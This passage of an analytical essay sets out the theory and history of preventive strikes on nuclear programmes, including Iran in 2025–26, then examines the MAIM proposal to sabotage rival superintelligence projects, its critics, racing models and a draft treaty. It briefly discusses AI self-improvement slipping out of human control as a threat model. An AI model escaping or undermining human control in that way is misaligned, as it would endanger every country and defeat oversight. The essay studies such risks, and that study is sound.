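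On 26 November Trump said that the United States "would absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain" if it resumed its strikes, but that "we haven't seen any real activity there" (Rai, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*, 2026). He had indicated that he might wait until the new year to take major action.

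## What the record and the theory say about striking early

Israel and the United States attacked Iran twice within nine months, although neither had shown that Iran's leaders had given the order to build a bomb. Such attacks sometimes result from bad intelligence or aggressive leaders, but a government that has accurate information and dislikes war can still find it rational to attack a rival that has not yet threatened it.

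### A promise that a rising state cannot keep

War destroys things that both sides would rather have kept, so two governments that agree on who would probably win could both do better by dividing what they are quarrelling over roughly as a war would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that anyone who calls a war rational must therefore explain what prevented this deal. Governments may bluff about their strength and determination and so misjudge each other, or one side may have no way to bind itself to keep the deal later, however sincere it is today. Fearon attributes preventive war to the second problem.

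Suppose two states divide a stake worth 100 a year, made up of territory, trade and influence. The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 60% chance once it has a nuclear weapon. A war would permanently destroy 10% of the stake, and the winner would take the rest.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of 90, or 63 a year, and the rising state can expect 27. Both would be better off with a peaceful division that gave the declining state, say, 68. But once the rising state has its weapon, it could expect 54 a year from a war, so it will demand at least that much and leave its rival with 46 at most. The declining state attacks because 63 a year is better than 46. The rising state could offer it the whole 100 in the first year, but the extra 37 would make up for only about two years of the losses that follow.

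Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduces the condition to one line. Let s be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and w the share of the stake that fighting destroys. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

s × (1 − w) > w

In the example, 0.3 × 0.9 is 0.27, well above 0.1. If war destroyed 25% of the stake, the left side would be 0.225 and the right side 0.25, and the two states would stay at peace. For a shift of 30 percentage points, the outcome changes from war to peace when war would destroy about 23% of the stake.

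Fearon's own condition for preventive war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift in power, c is the harm the declining state suffers by fighting, and δ is the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. As δ approaches 1, the right side approaches zero, because harm suffered once matters little compared with a permanent loss. Very patient states would then fight over tiny shifts. Powell's version seems more realistic, because the damage from a war also lasts.

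In Fearon's account, a declining state goes to war to avoid the poor settlement it would have to live with once its rival was stronger. He stresses that it need not expect the rival to attack, and neither state has misread the other's intentions. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over the price of oil.

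A government that reasons this way does not need to know whether a programme is meant for a weapon. A state that only wants the option of building a bomb also gains bargaining power from being close to one, though probably less than it would from having one. This helps to explain why Israel bombed the Syrian reactor without waiting for a finding about its purpose. It also explains why the incentive to strike often conflicts with the law of self-defence, which requires an attack to be coming. A declining state can have a reason to strike even if no attack would ever come.

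The shift has to be fast as well as large. If a rival's strength grows in small steps, the rival can make a small concession at each one, and no single step is worth a war. Powell describes a model in which two states bargain over territory that itself makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each small gain brings only a small increase in strength, but they may fight over a mountain pass that suddenly changes the balance. A first bomb looks like a sudden change. A slowly growing stock of enriched uranium looks more like a series of small steps, and Iran had enriched uranium to 60% for four years before anyone bombed its plants.

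Fearon also suggests that a rising state may benefit from giving up some of its new strength if this saves it from attack. The 2015 nuclear agreement worked roughly this way, because Iran accepted limits on its programme and did not just promise to behave well once it was strong. Such limits are easier to trust than promises because inspectors can check them, although either side can still withdraw, as the United States did in 2018.

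Powell adds another reason to fight that does not depend on a sudden shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a government may decide that one attempt to remove the threat would be cheaper. Henry Rowen's case for striking China in 1964 rested partly on this argument. The argument is weak when a strike would gain only a few years, because the attacker must then pay for both the strike and the deterrence that follows.

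### When the programme is hidden

A state that openly starts work on a bomb invites attack before it finishes. Debs and Monteiro (2014) build on this point in *Known Unknowns*, noting that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make, not from economic growth. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they cannot see it perfectly, the government may be tempted to build in secret and present them with a finished weapon. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building anything.

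On this account, secrecy makes war possible, and an innocent state can be attacked because it cannot prove its innocence. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this account fairly well. Relying on threats also creates a problem, because if the fear of attack persuades most would-be builders to give up, a larger share of the states still under suspicion will be innocent.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models how long a state should tolerate uncertainty about another state's nuclear weapons programme. The state seeking the bomb must complete a first stage before it can finish a weapon in the second, and the watching state only sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached. If the coming shift in power is big enough to justify a war, the watching state attacks as soon as it learns that the programme is in the second stage. If it learns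 that the programme is still in the first, it becomes less suspicious and keeps watching. If it learns nothing for long enough, it attacks on suspicion alone, and may be wrong about how far the programme has advanced.

The formula in Bas and Coe's online appendix shows how suspicion grows in the absence of news. Suppose a programme has a 20% chance each year of moving to the second stage, and a 20% chance each year of producing a bomb once there. After one year without news, the watching state should put the chance that the programme is in the second stage at about 17%, rising to 38% after three years and 50% after five.

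Silence is less alarming if the last stage is quick. With a 10% chance of reaching the second stage and a 30% chance of finishing it, suspicion never rises above 26%, because a programme that had got that far would probably have produced a bomb by now. This holds only because the model assumes everyone would notice the bomb at once. A government that thinks its rival could hide a finished weapon would find silence much less reassuring.

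Bas and Coe find that better monitoring makes the state doing the monitoring more patient and mistaken wars less likely. By the same logic, Iran's exclusion of inspectors from the bombed sites after June 2025 should have made another attack more likely. Another attack followed, but its timing seems to have depended more on where Ali Khamenei was than on the loss of inspections.

Bas and Coe also find that slowing a programme down can make a bomb more likely, because the watching state feels safe for longer and the extra years may more than make up for the slower pace. If Stuxnet delayed Iran, it may also have given Israel and the United States a reason to put off an air raid. Better monitoring can also backfire when reports are rare and the watching state is impatient. If a report shows that the programme is still in its first stage, the state may hold off, and the programme may finish before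 the next report. Some of these effects were established by simulation instead of proof, so they are best read as warnings about what can happen.

In a later study, Bas and Coe find that the two states are most likely to make a deal when a programme is either rudimentary or believed to be close to success, but not in between. The threat of immediate war backs a late deal, while only sanctions back an early one, but a late deal must also offer the state with the programme more. A government that expects a generous late offer will refuse the early one and keep building. This gives a state good reason to approach the threshold on purpose, which from outside would look just like an attempt to get a bomb as fast as possible.

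The 2016 model leaves out uncertainty about whether a state intends to build a weapon, which has come up in nearly every case since Osirak. The state in the model always wants a weapon, so its rival is uncertain only about the state's progress. In 2025, Israel and the United States largely agreed on how far Iran had got with its uranium but were unsure what its leader meant to do with it.

### A rule for deciding

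A simple decision rule can include uncertainty about intent. The rule and its numbers are an illustration, and no government is known to have used them. Let

- p be the chance that the programme is for weapons,
- L the loss if a weapon results,
- d the share of that loss that a strike would avert,
- C the cost of striking, and
- h the chance that a strike turns a hedger into a builder.

A strike averts a loss of d × L if the state is building a weapon. If it is only hedging, the strike averts nothing and creates an expected loss of h × L. The attacker pays C either way. Striking is therefore better than never striking only if

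p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × h × L

Solving for p gives the lowest probability at which a strike makes sense:

p > (C/L + h) ÷ (d + h)

Let L be 100 and C be 10. If a strike averts 40% of the loss and never turns a hedger into a builder, the attacker needs to be 25% sure that the programme is for weapons. If the strike has a 20% chance of turning a hedger into a builder, the attacker needs to be 50% sure. The table gives the required p for other values.

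| Share of the loss averted (d) | h = 0 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13% | 22% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, a strike averts so little that it is not worth carrying out even if the government is certain to build a bomb. How much a strike averts, d, depends on more than the damage to buildings. If the strike delays a bomb by six months and nothing else changes in that time, d is close to zero. It is larger if the delay is long, or if the government might fall, lose a war or sign an agreement before it can rebuild.

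Officials often argue that the danger is so great that even a small chance justifies a strike. Samuel Berger reasoned this way about nerve gas in the New York subway before the United States bombed Al-Shifa. His reasoning fits the rule only if h is zero. As L grows, C/L approaches zero and the required probability falls towards h ÷ (d + h), because a greater danger increases both the benefit of stopping a builder and the harm of creating one. With d at 0.4 and h at 0.2, that limit is 33%, however terrible the weapon.

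The rule treats a hedger as harmless unless someone attacks it, though hedgers sometimes decide to build for other reasons. It also includes only the attacker's own cost in C, so a government could enter a low figure while killing many people in the other country. L is the damage from a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that the new weapon leads to one, plus whatever bargaining power the rival gains, so an official who enters the destruction of a city as L has assumed that the rival will use the bomb.

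### What it is worth to wait

The rule compares striking now with never striking, but a government can usually wait and find out more. If L is 100, C is 10, d is 0.4 and h is 0.2, and the government is 60% sure it faces a builder, a strike makes sense because the threshold is 50%. The expected benefit of stopping builders is 24, and subtracting 10 for the strike itself and 8 for provoking hedgers leaves a net gain of 6.

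Now suppose the government expects a new source to report within a year. The source would find evidence of weapons work for 80% of builders and, mistakenly, for 10% of hedgers. If the government waits and strikes only if the source finds evidence, its expected gain more than doubles, to 13.2. It misses 20% of builders but spares 90% of the hedgers it would otherwise have bombed.

New evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. A government that started out 90% sure would still be 67% sure after the source had found nothing. If it would strike at either level, it gains nothing by waiting. An analyst who no longer believes that any report could clear the suspect will also see no point in waiting, but with less justification.

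Waiting is less valuable when a government may lose the chance to strike. In the example at 60%, waiting remains the better choice until the probability of losing that chance during the year passes about 55%. If the loss is certain, the government should strike at once, despite a 40% chance that the target state was only hedging. A government's belief about the deadline can therefore determine whether it strikes, even without new evidence about the programme's purpose. Israel's deadline in 1981 was the start-up of Iraq's reactor, and in 2025 it was mostly the expected repair of Iran's air defences.

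Estimates of the deadline for a strike deserve as much scrutiny as estimates of intent, but they rarely get it. A government that has already decided to attack will find it convenient to believe that the opportunity is about to pass. In August 1964, American analysts predicted that China's first nuclear test would come at least two months later than it did. The deadline can also depend on which government would attack. In 2025, Israel had no bomb that could reach the halls at Fordow, but the United States did.

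### Which programmes governments attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They tested statistically which features of the two states were associated with an attack.

The best predictor was violent conflict between them, with an estimated coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. The 95% range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is not. A team that reran the original data and code in 2020 got the same result, which confirms the arithmetic but not that the historians found all the cases.

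Highly authoritarian states were also more likely to be attacked. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann points out that every state attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, though several democracies had explored building a bomb or built one. Rivalry seems to matter more than the programme itself. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors.

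The statistics and the case histories conflict on whether fear of the consequences deters attackers. In the discussion-paper version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does so. Yet Fuhrmann's survey describes American officials who rejected strikes on China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and Indian officials who decided not to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because they expected to be condemned. The case histories are more convincing, because a country's overall military strength is a poor guide to what its enemies feared at a particular time.

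Bas and Coe concentrate on timing. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, in *Chicago Policy Review*, summarises their test of 219 peacetime cases. Attacks were rare even when a bomb seemed near, occurring in about 6% of cases where intelligence estimates placed it less than four years away and in 1.9% where it was further off. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to consider an attack seriously when the bomb seemed near. Rivalry may therefore explain who attacks whom, while intelligence estimates explain when governments start to consider attacking.

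Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, the two most famous, fit this pattern badly. Bas and Coe assume in their appendix that no potential attacker thought either country was close to success, since neither had finished the reactor it needed. Under their model, Israel would have kept watching. Israel attacked because it expected a later strike to spread radioactive material, a risk the model does not include.

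Comparisons between countries also miss differences between leaders. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson faced the same Chinese programme, run by an authoritarian government that had fought the United States in Korea. Kennedy kept looking for a way to stop it, but Johnson decided to let the test happen.

### What the attacks delayed

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) also summarise their second study, on the effectiveness of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime raids delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, either because they failed or because the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

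The Allied campaign against the Norsk Hydro plant in Norway, which made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, shows how much effort an attack could take. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942. Bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on it in November 1943, and it lost a few months of production. The following year, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its heavy water. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft badly damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants but missed others that planners did not know about or could not locate.

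The peacetime raids on Iraq and Syria had easier targets, because each country had put its most important work in one building. The two authors also thought that a raid could frighten off foreign suppliers, and cited France's refusal to help Iraq after 1981. That benefit is doubtful, since Dan Reiter found no solid evidence that the raid caused France to tighten its terms.

They found that the successful attacks came well before a weapon was near, which is also when international law gives an attacker the least support. By the time an attack would be lawful, the programme may have spread to a dozen sites. But this does not show that early strikes are wise, because an early attacker has the weakest evidence of the programme's purpose and so runs the greatest risk of hitting a state that is only hedging.

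Neither of their datasets reaches 2025, but in their 2012 article they thought an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread out its programme, might have secret plants and could rebuild without foreign help.

The first part held true for twelve years. Then Israel and Iran exchanged missiles and air strikes in 2024, and Israel attacked the nuclear programme the next year. This fits the theory well, since the attack came soon after the missing condition appeared. But the fighting in 2024 also wrecked much of Iran's air defence, so Israel had an easier target as well as a greater fear, and we cannot separate the effects of the two from one case.

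The second part of the forecast was more accurate about delay than about damage. The strikes of June 2025 did more harm to Iran's enrichment plants than the forecast would have suggested, but by American estimates they delayed the programme by only about six months.

### Too few raids, and the easiest targets

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941, but other counts differ. Fuhrmann's survey includes the American strikes on Iraqi nuclear sites in 1993 and 1998. Bas and Coe exclude those strikes as punishment rather than prevention, and add the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The attacks on Iran will also be hard to classify, because governments still dispute whether a war was already under way.

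With so few cases, each decision about what to include can change the result. Even if both raids on the shorter list count as successes, strikes that work only 22% of the time would produce that record about one time in twenty. The 219 cases in Bas and Coe's test are less informative than 219 independent cases would be, because they must include many of the same programmes year after year. Another of their tests covers just 22 episodes.

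A naive count makes striking look very effective. Iraq and Syria, the two states struck in peacetime, never got a bomb. Fuhrmann also lists six states, apart from Iran, that someone considered attacking in peacetime but did not attack, and all six built nuclear weapons: China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea.

But governments choose which programmes to attack. They bombed exposed, unfinished reactors in Iraq and Syria, which could do little in return. They held back from programmes that were further along, better protected, or run by states able to start a serious war. At the last minute, India called off an approved raid on Pakistan that could easily have led to such a war. The six states that got nuclear weapons might have done so even if they had been attacked, and Iraq and Syria might have failed without being bombed. None of the six has used a nuclear weapon in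 war, and South Africa later dismantled its own, so leaving them alone has so far done much less harm than supporters of an attack feared.

The list of spared states is probably incomplete too. Researchers learn about unexecuted plans from memoirs and declassified papers, and some governments release such papers far more freely than others. Bas and Coe had no such papers for Iran, so they had to assume that the United States or Israel seriously considered attacking it in 2003 and 2005. They say their results hold without this assumption.

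An estimate of delay also needs a date when the bomb would otherwise have been ready, which nobody can observe. Bas and Coe stipulated that Iraq would have acquired nuclear weapons without the 1991 Gulf War. This is a sensible reading of the evidence, but it means their data depend partly on a historical judgement. Averages also combine very different cases. According to research published by Harvard's Belfer Center, bombing a single research reactor may have quite different effects from bombing a state that is mastering every step of producing nuclear material.

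The chance that a strike will push a hedging state to build a weapon is the hardest number to estimate. Braut-Hegghammer concludes from the Iraqi case that preventive attacks can increase the long-term risk of a bomb. Syria, however, did not rebuild its reactor after the strike. If both states were only hedging beforehand, strikes provoked one of the two, but historians have not settled what either state intended.

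## A proposal for AI: sabotaging a rival's bid for superintelligence

Some strategists want governments to treat the most advanced AI projects much as Israel and the United States have treated Iran's nuclear programme. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI data company Scale AI. They predict that if one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They think states that expect this will be less likely to try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

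### Why a rival's success would be a threat

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival who builds it endangers other states whether or not the rival can control it. A rival who keeps control could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. It might learn to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that works, so that other states' nuclear weapons would no longer protect them. If the rival loses control, the AI could endanger every country, including the rival's own.

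This argument depends less on intent than the case against a nuclear programme does. A bomb does nothing until someone orders its use, but on this account even a well-meaning state could cause a disaster by accident. The argument depends much more on forecasts, however, because nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, whereas American officials in 1964 knew what a nuclear weapon could do.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, published in April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that the first state to build a superintelligence would dominate the rest. They wrote that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. They also thought that states could probably protect enough of their nuclear forces to retaliate. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at his centre, answered several critics that September in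 *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They replied that a short lead could become overwhelming once AI does the research.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose "intelligence recursion" as a threshold for sabotage, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, equivalent to a million researchers, but their argument holds with a much smaller gain. A tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one, so a country six months behind at the start would soon be five years behind, measured at the earlier pace of progress. They also think that a state that ran a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it.

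*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a state has an incentive for preventive war if it believes that its rival's AI will be decisive, even if that belief is wrong. The incentive is stronger if the rival cannot credibly promise restraint, as in Fearon's and Powell's models.

### From spying to air strikes

The proposed ladder of responses starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a rival's model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges. The ladder then rises to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. The top step is attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

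They expect sabotage to be fairly easy because training the best models takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide or defend. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

The proposal also asks states to make the standoff safer. Each side should explain in advance what it would do at each stage, build large data centres away from cities, and let others check what the centres are for. States should also agree not to fortify them, an agreement modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues see MAIM as a temporary arrangement that would give states time and a reason to develop better inspections.

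Writing between the wars of 2025 and 2026, Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The comparison is fair in that both aim to stop a programme before it produces a weapon, but Iran is a discouraging example. MAIM needs states to tolerate both sabotage and inspections, and Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. A defender of MAIM could answer that Iran had no way to stop a US programme in return, and that two equally vulnerable states might be more willing to bargain.

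### Acting on a mistake

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither the United States nor China could watch the other well enough for MAIM to work. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing ahead when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new method that let China win with fewer chips. Each government would know that the other could make such mistakes, and might attack first because it expected to be attacked. Spying could make matters worse, because the agents who monitor a rival's progress could also steal the secrets needed to catch up.

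Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, raised a related concern in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarise it, poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead to a premature attack that escalates.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but blame them on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that agreed inspections and a known series of escalating responses would make mistakes less likely. They have a point, since governments considered attacking nuclear programmes long before anyone had a theory of it. But they hope that governments will become more accepting of sabotage against superintelligence projects. If that happened before inspections existed, governments could more easily attack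 on bad evidence.

Their account of how to recognise a hostile rival has the same weakness. If a state protects its project against sabotage and refuses inspections, they write, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a company would also protect its data centres against thieves, and the threat of sabotage gives every state another reason to do so. Iraq hid its nuclear work after the attack on Osirak, and Iran dug a nuclear site into a mountain. Analysts who treat such precautions as proof of hostile intent may be looking at a response to their own government's threats.

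### A threshold that could pass too quickly

David Abecassis, who works on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years under most projections. They add that inspections could support an earlier threshold if a recursion proved too fast.

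Even a few months might be too short. The Syrian reactor was a single building of a familiar design, yet months passed between the first photographs from inside it and the Israeli raid. Analysts watching an AI laboratory would need to establish whether people or AI systems were doing the research, and then persuade a president to risk a war over it. An earlier threshold would give them more time but also catch more projects that were never going to produce a superintelligence.

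Wildeford and Delaney think the more likely problem is gradual progress, with no obvious point at which to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without an exact line. They note that the United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks might provoke a nuclear response, and no one has taken down the American power grid to test the limit.

Recursion is a clearer threshold than "advanced AI", but a laboratory could approach it in small steps. It might let AI write the code, then choose the experiments, then judge the results, while a few people still approved the plan. This would not meet a strict definition of fully autonomous research, but it could be nearly as fast.

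### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman and his colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. The state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up because of the threat or ignores the threat and is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Abecassis agrees that sabotage would not harm a determined state enough to stop it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 5. If sabotage only destroys the project, the state should race whenever it has more than a 5% chance of avoiding sabotage. If its rivals would also impose a further loss of 20 as punishment, that chance has to be above about 21%. An effective deterrent therefore needs some punishment beyond the loss of the project, and the harsher punishments are on the upper rungs of the ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

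Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the riskiest methods so as not to be sabotaged. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a rival down, but it offers much less than mutual assured destruction does.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a target could deter sabotage by threatening retaliation. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. The United States could also promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney do not think this policy is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

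Hendrycks and Khoja say that such objections judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They argue that a state would sabotage a project because it felt threatened, so it would not matter whether the victim could identify the saboteur. This does not answer the worry about credibility, which their own example of the power grid strengthens. If fear of an American response has protected the grid, it should also protect the power station beside an American data centre. They also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, but anonymous sabotage gives no warning if the rival blames a technical fault.

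Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The nuclear cases support the point about nuclear-armed rivals. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed them. In 1969, when China already had the bomb, the Soviet Union threatened its nuclear sites but did not attack them.

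Rendall and colleagues qualify this by noting that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see its rival's AI improving explosively. The activity also may not look harmless for long. They quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese official who believed that would have a reason to see American data centres as a threat.

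### Acting first by deploying first

A state that fears losing the race could also try to win it by deploying its own AI before it is safe. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this kind of pre-emption between two states that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that the AI is safe, D the harm to each state if it is not, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the two states can expect

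leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The harm from a catastrophe appears in both lines because waiting does not protect the follower from the leader's mistake. It cancels out when a state compares leading with following, so the state deploys whenever V is above I ÷ π, however large D is.

Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, with V at 100, D at 200 and I at 10. The leader's expected loss is 60 and the follower's is 100, so both states rush to lead, although each would lose nothing if neither deployed. This happens whenever V is between 20 and 220, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper limit to 420. By contrast, a state in a nuclear standoff can expect to survive if it holds back from a first strike, so the prospect of a worse war makes it more cautious.

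The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you do not. Tan contrasts this model with an earlier one in which states choose whether to race at all, and a big enough danger can keep both from racing. Tan's model describes a race in which neither side believes the other will stop.

Tan's model leaves out sabotage. If a state in the example could reliably stop its rival at a loss of less than 60, it would prefer that to deploying an unsafe system. This is roughly the argument for MAIM. But the rival could do the same, and each act of sabotage might gain only a few months.

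Tan also finds that inspections reduce the pressure to race while both states are far from superintelligence, but can make them rush near the end. A state that learns its rival is almost ready may deploy whatever it has. Under MAIM, the same finding would be the signal for sabotage. Tan proposes splitting the gains to reduce the pressure to rush, since neither state would benefit from deploying first if each were sure of half.

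### A treaty with force behind it

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt because states would break it unless someone threatened force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that includes such a threat. The United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and the treaty would require monitoring above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

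Article XII of the draft lets a member take "Protective Actions" against any state or group, including states that never joined or have left. These actions range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes. The member needs credible evidence that the target is trying to build or deploy superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits, or is about to. Any action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

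The draft also tries to prevent abuse. A member may not use the article as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. It must publicly state what it has attacked and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the threat has gone. An Executive Council, which would start with the United States and China, reviews each action and can call for sanctions if the action was unjustified. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate against measured actions.

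This would solve some of the problems with MAIM. Members would have agreed on the limit in advance, and a large secret training run would be better evidence of bad faith than a large open one is today. But nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system needs, so the limit is a cautious guess. Applying the draft would also still require judging whether activities are "aimed at" superintelligence, much as William Foster's 1968 test required judging whether nuclear work was aimed at a bomb.

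The safeguards are weakest before an attack. One member can decide alone that it has enough evidence, and the Council reviews the decision only afterwards. But the whole Council must agree to send inspectors to a suspected site. Under these rules, a member could attack a site more easily than it could have it inspected. Scher and colleagues expect members to wait for rulings because the deadlines are short, but admit that no agreement could stop a state from acting if it thought its security required it.

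Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. These show that states take such action, but not that the law allows it. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty.

### A training run and the law of self-defence

Article XII claims that the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter may require states to act before anyone builds a superintelligence. Few lawyers have examined that idea directly. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen come closest in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, a summary of their 2024 study of whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. They conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not use force against it in self-defence.

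The writing on the nuclear cases predates MAIM, but the cases suggest that an attack on a training run that might produce a superintelligence would also be hard to justify. If owning a finished nuclear arsenal does not by itself justify an attack, owning a half-trained model hardly could. A government could argue that it faced its last window of opportunity, since recursive self-improvement might leave no later chance to act. But Michael Schmitt's version of that test also considers intent and capability, and a rival that says it is building a commercial product, with a system that does not yet work, would fit it poorly.

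The danger of losing control of a superintelligence fits the law even less well, because self-defence is a response to an attack and nobody would intend one. A government might instead plead necessity, which can excuse some breaches of international law when a state faces a grave and imminent peril. This suggests that necessity might cover limited sabotage. It would be a weak excuse for bombing, though, because it does not excuse breaches of the most basic rules, which lawyers generally take to include the ban on aggression.

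Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would loosen the requirement of imminence by letting AI systems authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent, a position they call highly provocative. But they still have in mind threats that someone will use force. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from the danger of AI itself and derives duties to take precautions and cooperate with other states.

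Sabotage that falls short of force is easier to justify legally. Corn and Jensen think most cyber operations, including corrupting a rival's data, would fall below that level and so would not need a claim of self-defence. Such operations could still break the rule against intervention, which forbids states from coercing each other over matters each is entitled to decide for itself. They think the intended outcome matters most. Quietly slowing a project might be lawful, but using sabotage to dictate China's choices might not be.

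If they are right, MAIM has a legal problem that secret sabotage may not have. MAIM is meant to make a rival give up a project, which looks like coercion, and it works only if the rival knows about the threat. By inference, a government that announced it would bomb data centres if a rival began a recursion could also break the Charter's ban on threats of force before it attacked anything, unless the bombing itself would be lawful.

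The line between sabotage and force probably does not match the proposed ladder either. Under the Tallinn Manual's standard, covert sabotage that physically wrecked chips would count as force, though it is only one rung above spying. Deleting a model that cost billions to train might not count, because it would cause no physical damage.

A treaty could change some of this because, as Corn and Jensen note, force is lawful if the target state consents. Members of the draft agreement would arguably have consented in advance, but it is doubtful that a member's consent would still hold if it objected at the time of the attack. A state that never joined would not have consented at all.

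If governments bombed data centres, the law on how wars are fought would apply as well. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must treat a data centre as civilian unless it makes an effective contribution to military action or is intended for such use. Even then, the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians and look for less damaging alternatives. Putting data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, would protect the people who would otherwise live nearby, but not a hospital hundreds of kilometres away that ran on the same computers.

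## What evidence of AI capability would show

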